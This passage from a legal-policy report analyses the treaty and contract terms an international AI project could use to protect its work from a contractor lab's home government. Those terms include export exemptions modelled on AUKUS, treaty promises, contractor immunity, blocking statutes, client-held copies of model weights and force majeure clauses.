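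The engineer who taught the Japanese colleague would probably never face a trial if the project refused to waive immunity and the United States had not withdrawn it. But the government would have other options, such as having BIS cut the whole project off from American goods, as the Commerce Department did to Dresser France in 1982.

### What immunity leaves untouched

Much of what the project needs would come from people and companies that have no immunity at all:

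| What the project or its staff need | How the home government could interfere |
|---|---|
| Chips | Tell the manufacturer or its suppliers not to ship them |
| Cloud services | Order the provider to close the project's accounts |
| Technology brought in from companies | Require a license before the company shares it |
| Passports | Refuse, revoke or decline to renew them |
| Families | Question relatives at home, or stop them from leaving |
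| Later careers | Withhold security clearances and government jobs |

The first three also apply to the hired lab. If the project employed its own staff, it would need no contractor, but it would still have suppliers, and the chip controls apply to an international organization as they do to anyone else. The project would also become independent slowly. Its engineers would start with only what they had learned at their old companies, some of which those companies own as trade secrets, and they would need years to develop methods that were clearly the project's own.

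A home state might also reach immune staff by revoking their passports. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer living in West Germany who had set out to expose American agents. The government did not have to convict him of anything first. The 1946 convention lets the UN issue its own travel document, which member states must accept, but the holder may still need visas. An engineer without a passport could probably stay in Switzerland, which issues identity cards to the staff of international organizations, but might eventually have trouble getting to the data center in Norway.

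A government can reach relatives at home more easily than staff abroad. In the Mazilu case, Judge Jens Evensen wrote that an expert's protection must extend to the expert's family to a reasonable degree, since a government can damage the expert's independence by making the family suffer. The court did not adopt this view in its opinion. The 1946 convention gives little protection to relatives who never left the home country.

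Many of the project's engineers would expect to go home after a few years, and this may give their government its greatest leverage. The Soviet Union used such leverage systematically by lending its citizens to the UN on temporary contracts, so that their careers continued to depend on Moscow. When one of them, Vladimir Yakimetz, applied for asylum in the United States in 1983 and resigned from his Soviet posts, the UN let his contract expire. He challenged the decision before the UN's staff tribunal and lost, and the World Court declined to overturn the ruling in 1987.

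The United States would not need such heavy-handed measures. An American in their thirties who works for the project might later want a job at an American lab that does classified work. The government decides who gets a security clearance, and it can ask what the applicant did in Oslo and whose side they took when Washington objected.

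## Which treaty and contract terms would reduce the home government's reach?

The terms that would best protect the project need the home government's consent, because only that government can give up its own powers. Without its consent, the other members can still discourage interference or prepare for it.

This table ranks the main options roughly by their legal force against the home government:

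| Term | What it addresses | Who must agree | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing exemption | Export licensing | Congress or a US agency | It leaves out the most sensitive technology |
| Treaty promise | Potentially every home-state power | The home state and usually its legislature | A security exception, a later statute or withdrawal |
| Contractor immunity | Prosecutions and lawsuits | The home state | It covers only the host state |
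| Blocking statute | Foreign orders to a company | The host state or the EU | The company obeys its home government anyway |
| Client's own copy of the weights | Orders to stop work | The lab, and the home state if a license is needed | The copy goes out of date |
| Several contractors | Dependence on one government | The client and the labs | Each lab becomes essential |
| Notice and risk clauses | Secrecy and financial loss | The lab | Gag orders, and laws that excuse the lab |

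### A standing exemption from export licensing

The best existing model comes from the arms trade. Since September 1, 2024, companies and agencies in the United States, Britain and Australia have been able to share most military technology without a State Department license. Congress ordered the exemption in a December 2023 defense law, after the Australian and British governments complained for years about American paperwork. The three countries are partners in AUKUS, which aims to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines.

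eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation* sets out the main conditions:

- The activity must be to or within the territory of one of the three countries.
- Each party must be an eligible US person registered with the State Department, a national government agency, or an "Authorized User", meaning a British or Australian organization that the governments have vetted.
- The item must not be on a list of excluded technologies.
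- The transfer must stay below certain values and must not involve manufacturing significant military equipment abroad.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126* excludes important items, including many missile parts, the F-22 fighter, nuclear weapons items, and the know-how for designing and building crewed submarines. According to the Federal Register (2025), one commenter objected that the submarine exclusions would disrupt AUKUS itself, but the State Department kept them. An exemption for the AI project could similarly cover almost everything except the weights.

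By December 2025, more than 700 British and Australian entities had become Authorized Users. The department estimated that about 18% of license requests for the two countries still fell outside the exemption because of the list. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average. Although that is quick for a submarine part, it is slow for a lab that wants to send its client new model weights every week.

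By default, the list also excludes everything in Category XXI of the US Munitions List, which covers military items that no other entry describes. If the State Department put a new AI model in that category, the exemption would not cover it unless the department said so in writing.

Partners can sometimes negotiate a shorter list of exclusions. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) records that the department first proposed a specific exclusion for source code but removed it after public comments. The AI project's members would have the most influence before a rule covering the project took effect.

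The United States keeps some control after the first transfer, even under the exemption. If a British company uses American technical data to make a weapon, it still needs the State Department's authorization to send that weapon to a fourth country. The AI project would therefore want an exemption that covered all ten members and any that joined later. Otherwise, a new member could still need the US government's permission to receive the model.

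In return, Congress required the partners' export controls to be comparable to American ones, and Australia made it a crime to share certain military technology with foreigners inside Australia without a permit. The AI project's members might have to adopt similar controls, which would give each of them more power over its own citizens working on the project.

For the invented example, the most useful version would be a statute that named the project and covered weights, source code, know-how and all the project's vetted staff, whatever their nationality. BIS could not amend a statute on its own, as it can License Exception GOV. The statute would need to rule out is-informed letters explicitly, because BIS might otherwise use one to reimpose the license requirement.

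Even under a generous export exemption, the government would keep its other powers. The State Department says its rules on registration, record-keeping and penalties still apply to companies using the AUKUS exemption. The government could also still issue a priority order under the Defense Production Act, freeze a company's assets or secretly demand its data.

Putting such terms into effect would also take time. The United States signed an earlier defense trade treaty with Britain in 2007, but it did not enter into force until April 2012. The Federal Register's *Implementation of the Defense Trade Cooperation Treaty* (2013) implemented a similar treaty with Australia a year later. The first license-free transfers under the newer exemption came about eight months after the 2023 law, so a determined Congress can move faster.

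### A treaty promise not to use home-state powers

A treaty promise could cover the powers that an exemption leaves out. The United States would agree not to use its authority over the lab to stop, redirect or spy on the lab's work for the project. If it broke the promise, the other nine members could claim that it had violated international law, but the lab might not be able to rely on the treaty in an American court.

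The leading case, Medellín v. Texas, arose from a 2004 World Court judgment. The court held that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexican prisoners that they could contact their consulate, and that it had to review their cases. One of them, José Medellín, was on death row in Texas. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply, but in 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that neither the memorandum nor the World Court's judgment bound Texas, which executed Medellín that August.

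Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), a treaty is binding domestic law only if Congress has passed a statute to carry it out, or the treaty conveys an intention to be "self-executing" and the Senate approved it on that basis. The project's founders could therefore state in the treaty that each member's courts must apply the promise directly. Having Congress pass a statute as well would be safer, since judges can disagree about what a treaty's wording means.

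Ratifying a treaty takes the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A statute needs only simple majorities in both houses and the president's signature, although opponents in the Senate can often force supporters to find 60 votes there. If the president made the promise alone, a later president could abandon it fairly easily.

Congress could also override the promise. American courts give treaties and statutes equal rank, so the later one prevails if they conflict. But judges try to avoid finding a conflict. In 1987 Congress banned the Palestine Liberation Organization from keeping offices in the United States, and the Justice Department sued to close its mission to the UN in New York. In 1988 a federal judge refused to order the closure because Congress had not clearly said it meant to override the 1947 US agreement with the UN. A promise to the AI project would probably survive a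 new general export law, but not one that named the project.

The hardest part would be getting the home government to make the promise at all. Governments usually keep a security exception in agreements that restrict their economic powers. The main world trade agreement, for example, lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances. Negotiators have good reason to want such an exception, since they can't know what their government will need to do in ten years. It might discover that the lab employs a spy, or that the lab's model helps people make biological weapons.

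Such a security exception would make the promise weakest in the dispute the project's members most fear, because the home government would justify almost any order to an AI lab on security grounds. The members could ask for an independent panel to review the government's use of the exception. World Trade Organization panels have done this since 2019, but the United States rejects their authority to judge its security needs.

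The United States could also leave the treaty. In October 2018 the World Court ordered it to lift some sanctions on Iran, relying on a 1955 friendship treaty. The United States announced the same day that it was ending that treaty.

A more modest promise would be easier to get and perhaps more useful. The home government could agree to give 30 days' notice before an order took effect, explain its reasons to members' officials with security clearances, and let existing work continue in the meantime. Commerce imposed and lifted its June 2026 controls on Anthropic within 18 days, so a 30-day delay might have avoided the shutdown. It might also have made Anthropic less willing to settle quickly. The government would want an exception for emergencies, but a promise with a narrow exception would still be better than 90 minutes to comply.

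### What the space station and ITER members promised

Governments promised to share technology in two large science projects but kept their export laws. The partners in the International Space Station signed their current agreement in 1998, and the members of ITER, the fusion project, signed theirs in 2006.

| | Space station | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Must a member make a transfer that its export laws forbid? | No | No |
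| Promises about companies | Members try to process their requests quickly, but national law applies | Contracts must provide access to relevant intellectual property |
| Limits on use | The sender can restrict marked data to station work | Peaceful purposes only |
| Effect of leaving | Duties to protect data already received continue | Members cannot give notice for the first ten years, and the host cannot leave |

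Article 19 of the space station agreement, as published in JAXA's *Exchange of Data and Goods*, requires partners to transfer technical data and goods that "both parties to any transfer" consider necessary. The US government could therefore refuse an item by saying it was unnecessary. Even if it agreed the item was necessary, it would not have to break its own export rules to supply it.

ITER's carve-out is even broader. Under Article 20(5) of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), the agreement does not require members to transfer technology contrary to national export controls or related laws. Members must license the intellectual property they create for the project to one another, irrevocably and royalty-free, for use in publicly funded fusion research. But these licenses are not very helpful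 if the law bars the engineers who understand a method from explaining it.

If the AI project's founders copied either clause, the United States could block the handover of the weights without breaking the treaty. They would do better to copy some smaller provisions, such as the rule that space station partners normally share without special restrictions the data needed for safety and for fitting parts together. The AI project could have a similar rule for security flaws, test results and shutdown procedures.

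The space station partners also agreed that data sent to the European Space Agency would normally count as sent to all the European partner states and to the agency's station contractors. A similar rule would spare the AI project many arguments about whether an engineer in Norway could show the code to a Japanese colleague, provided that national export law followed it too.

ITER's ten-year wait before members can withdraw is also worth copying, because it would make it harder for the home state to escape its promises by leaving. But no court can decide a dispute between ITER's members without their consent. They must consult and can ask for mediation, and arbitration requires their agreement. A project that expects conflict with its largest member should have compulsory arbitration.

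Both projects have nevertheless continued through serious political disputes. Russia shipped a large magnet coil to ITER in November 2022, eight months after it invaded Ukraine. Russia and the United States also kept running the space station together. Governments had strong practical reasons to cooperate, and probably needed little persuading by treaty. They might behave differently if they thought a shared model could give a rival a military advantage.

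### Immunity for the contractor

States can give contractors immunity, but most precedents protect them from the country where they work and leave them answerable to their home country.

American forces in Germany use civilian technical experts, some of them employed by private companies. Under a 1959 agreement that supplements NATO's treaty on the status of foreign troops, Germany treats qualifying experts like the forces' own civilian employees. This gives them some relief from German law, but the United States gave up no authority over them.

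In Iraq, immunity from local courts did not protect American contractors from trial in the United States. In June 2004 the American-led occupation authority made foreign contractors immune from Iraqi legal process for acts under their contracts. In September 2007 guards from Blackwater, an American security company, shot and killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. The US government prosecuted four of the guards in Washington, and a jury convicted them in 2014. President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

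Civilian organizations tend to offer contractors less. In recent agreements with countries that host its peacekeepers, the UN has obtained tax and travel benefits for its contractors, but not the immunity from legal process that its staff have. ITER's members gave immunities to its staff, the members' representatives and their experts, but did not mention contractors.

A lab would also have trouble claiming its client's immunity without an express agreement. NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, argued that it should be immune from a lawsuit by WhatsApp because it had acted for foreign governments. A federal appeals court in California rejected the argument in 2021.

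In the invented example, immunity in Norway and Switzerland would protect the lab only against the two governments least likely to interfere. The project needs the United States to agree that its courts may not punish the lab for following the project's instructions. The treaty should name the contractor and say that this rule applies in the contractor's home state.

Congress would be reluctant to agree to this for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It might accept a narrower rule that protected the lab and its employees from prosecution for an authorized transfer but not from claims for damages.

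### Blocking statutes

A *blocking statute* forbids companies to obey certain foreign laws or orders. The host state or the EU can pass one without asking the home government, which makes it attractive to the other members. But the company then has to break one of two laws, and it will usually break the one with the smaller penalty.

The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996 to counter American sanctions that restricted European trade with Cuba, Iran and Libya, as *Interpreting an unsatisfactory EU Blocking Statute* explains. The statute prohibits the companies it covers from complying with the foreign laws on its list. The list mostly concerns Cuba and Iran and has not included the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), so the EU would have to add them before the statute could help against an export order.

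The statute covers companies incorporated in the EU, including subsidiaries of American companies, but not their American parents. Norway and Switzerland, which are outside the EU, would need their own laws.

Bank Melli Iran's lawsuit against Telekom Deutschland shows how the statute works. The bank had a branch in Germany and bought phone and internet services from Telekom, part of a group that earned about half its revenue in the United States. After the United States restored sanctions on the bank in 2018, Telekom ended the contracts early without giving reasons, and the bank sued.

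In December 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the EU's ban on complying with listed American sanctions laws applies even if no American official has ordered a company to comply. The court's *The prohibition imposed by EU law on complying with secondary sanctions* (2021) also explains that a company may normally end a contract without giving a reason. But if the company appears to have done so to comply with a listed law, it must prove that it had another motive, or a court can keep the contract in force.

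The company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously harm its interests or the EU's. It can also argue that keeping the contract would cause it disproportionate economic loss, although a court may hold it against the company if it didn't ask for permission.

The second defense would greatly weaken the statute for an AI lab, because a European subsidiary that depends on its American parent for models, chips and staff would almost always face a huge loss if it disobeyed the US government. American penalties are also harsher. Germany can fine a company up to €500,000 for breaking the EU ban, while a willful violation of American export law can bring 20 years in prison.

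A blocking statute would be most useful to a subsidiary that wanted to keep working and could do so without its parent. As in 1982, the subsidiary could tell Washington that its host government had left it no choice. American judges might sympathize, but they do not have to accept the excuse. In a 1987 case about a French aircraft maker, the Supreme Court said that a foreign blocking statute does not stop an American court from ordering a party to produce evidence.

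Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to take adequate steps to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU if access would conflict with EU or member-state law. This could cover weights and training logs, which mostly fall outside the EU's privacy rules. A provider may comply with a demand based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. Without such an agreement, it must check whether the foreign legal system requires specific, proportionate reasons for the demand and lets a court review the provider's objections.

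The provider must also tell its customer about the request before complying, except where the request serves law enforcement and secrecy is necessary. This helps the client, but it does not cancel an American gag order. The article is written for cloud services, so the project would have a better claim against the company that stored its weights than against the lab that trained them.

Under Article 271 of Switzerland's criminal code, anyone who performs an official act for a foreign state on Swiss territory without permission can already go to prison. A lab manager who collected evidence at the project's Swiss seat for an American investigation might break this law. The manager could probably avoid the problem by downloading the files from California, if the project had given the lab access to them.

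### A copy of the weights in the client's hands

If the project already has the weights when an order arrives, the government can't get them back by instructing the lab. In a real dispute, possession might protect the project better than several of the legal terms above.

The lab should deliver copies of the weights throughout training instead of one copy at the end. If a training run takes 100 days and the lab delivers a copy every five days, the project would lose at most five days of completed training to a sudden order. With a single delivery planned for the last day, it could lose all 99 days of training to an order on day 99.

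The project would also need the training code, the data, and the other saved information needed to restart a training run. Its own staff should practice restarting the model without the lab's help. Otherwise, they might discover during a dispute that the model depends on a program running in San Francisco.

Some clients of software companies use *escrow*, in which a third party holds the code and releases it if the supplier fails. This would be a poor substitute because releasing the copy or its key in Norway could require a license, so the home government might block the release just when the project needed it. The same problem would arise if the project had an encrypted copy but the lab still held the key.

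Delivery in advance also has limits. Each delivery from California is an export, so the home government can stop future deliveries. BIS could also require a license for the project to move its existing copy from Norway to Switzerland, and American suppliers might stop serving a project that ignored that requirement.

The copy would also lose value as other labs released better models. The project would still have good reason to insist on a copy, because it might support the work for a few months while the project looked for another contractor.

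### Dividing the work among companies from several states

The project could hire labs from several countries so that no single government could stop it. Whether this works depends on how the project divides the tasks among the labs.

Suppose the project hires three labs, each with a different home government, and each government has a 5% chance of stopping its own lab in a given year. If the project needs all three labs and the governments act independently, the chance that the work halts is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, nearly three times the risk with one lab. If each lab can do the whole job alone, the work halts only if all three are stopped, and the chance of that is 0.05³, or about 0.01%.

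The real risk with three interchangeable labs would be higher, since allied governments often act together and all three labs might use the same American chips. Three labs would also cost far more than one because the project would have to pay for duplicate work. The labs would have to share enough technology to replace one another, which could require export licenses from each lab's home government.

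ITER's members have partly used this approach. Europe and Japan both made the large coils that surround the reactor, and Europe and South Korea both made sections of its vacuum vessel, but the United States alone was responsible for the central magnet. The AI project could likewise let one lab lead the training and duplicate the work whose loss would harm it most, such as running the finished model and fixing its security flaws.

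### Notice of government orders

The contract should require the lab to tell the project quickly, if the law allows, about any government order, demand or investigation that affects the project's work. The home government would not have to agree to this clause. Early notice would give the project time to make copies, assert the immunity of its archives or ask a court to let it intervene.

The reporting clause should cover informal requests as well as binding orders. A lab that had promised to report only orders would not have had to report the White House's September 2026 request to withhold models from British testers.

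Gag orders are the obvious weakness, because they can stop the lab from disclosing government demands. Some companies try to get around them with a *warrant canary*, a regular statement that they have received no secret demands, which they stop publishing if they receive one. The project could ask its lab for a weekly statement like this. But a judge might treat stopping the statements as an illegal disclosure, and American courts have not settled whether the government can make a company keep publishing a statement that has become false. The lab might also stop for an innocent reason, such as new legal advice.

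### Who pays when the lab has to stop

Contracts often include a *force majeure* clause, which excuses a party that can't perform because of events outside its control. Withers' *Force majeure and the Iran conflict* notes that many such clauses expressly mention "governmental action" or "orders of any governmental authority". Even without such a clause, courts generally will not require a company to do something that has become illegal in the place where it must be done.

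A dispute over radios shows how badly a foreign client can fare when the home government intervenes. Harriscom, a Swedish distributor, sold radios in Iran for Harris, an American manufacturer. In December 1985 US customs officials detained a shipment of spare parts worth $663,869. After more than six months of talks with three government departments, Harris agreed to "voluntarily withdraw" from the Iranian market. The government let Harris fill only three of Harriscom's eight outstanding orders.

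Harriscom sued Harris and lost in *Harriscom Svenska, AB v. Harris Corporation* (2d Cir. 1993). The contracts excused Harris for "governmental interference", and the Second Circuit held that Harris's withdrawal was not really voluntary, because the government had the power to force it and Harris would have been foolhardy to resist. Harriscom lost its expected profits and $270,000 in guarantees to its Iranian customer, and Harris kept a $150,000 deposit that the contract called non-refundable.

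Two other parts of the ruling are a concern for an AI project. The court did not require Harris to supply the radios through its licensee in India, so a lab might not have to use its foreign subsidiary to finish the work. American rules changed in November 1987 to allow sales under some existing contracts, but the court held that Harris did not have to apply for permission because its obligation had ended in 1986. A lab could similarly leave the project permanently after an order that lasted 18 days.

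A company is not always excused from a contract when its home government intervenes. Parsons & Whittemore, an American company, was building a paper mill in Egypt when war broke out in 1967, and it abandoned the job after a US government agency withdrew funding. Quimbee's *Parsons & Whittemore Overseas Co. v. Societe Generale de L'Industrie du Papier* reports that arbitrators excused the company for only about a month and awarded damages to its Egyptian client. An American appeals court upheld the award in 1974. But the US government had withdrawn money rather than forbidden the work, so a lab with a written order from the Commerce Department to stop work would have a much better defense.

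The project can improve its position by negotiating for the lab to pay compensation if the lab's home government stops the work. Under the general principle that Trans-Lex sets out, an event does not excuse a party's failure to perform if the party accepted the risk of that event in the contract. The lab would charge a great deal for accepting this risk, and might refuse, since it can't control what the government does.

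The promise, like any contract term, also could not override the Defense Production Act's shield against damages, which applies even if a court later finds the government's order invalid, according to the U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations* (2019). The project could choose arbitration in Switzerland and ask for a guarantee from a bank with little American business, so that it would not have to collect the money in the United States.

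It would be simpler for the project to pay the lab only for work it has already received. If it paid $500 million at the end of each quarter, a stop order could delay the project but would not leave the lab holding a large deposit. The contract should also suspend the lab's duties during a stop order instead of ending them, and require the lab to apply for any available license and resume work within days of getting government permission.
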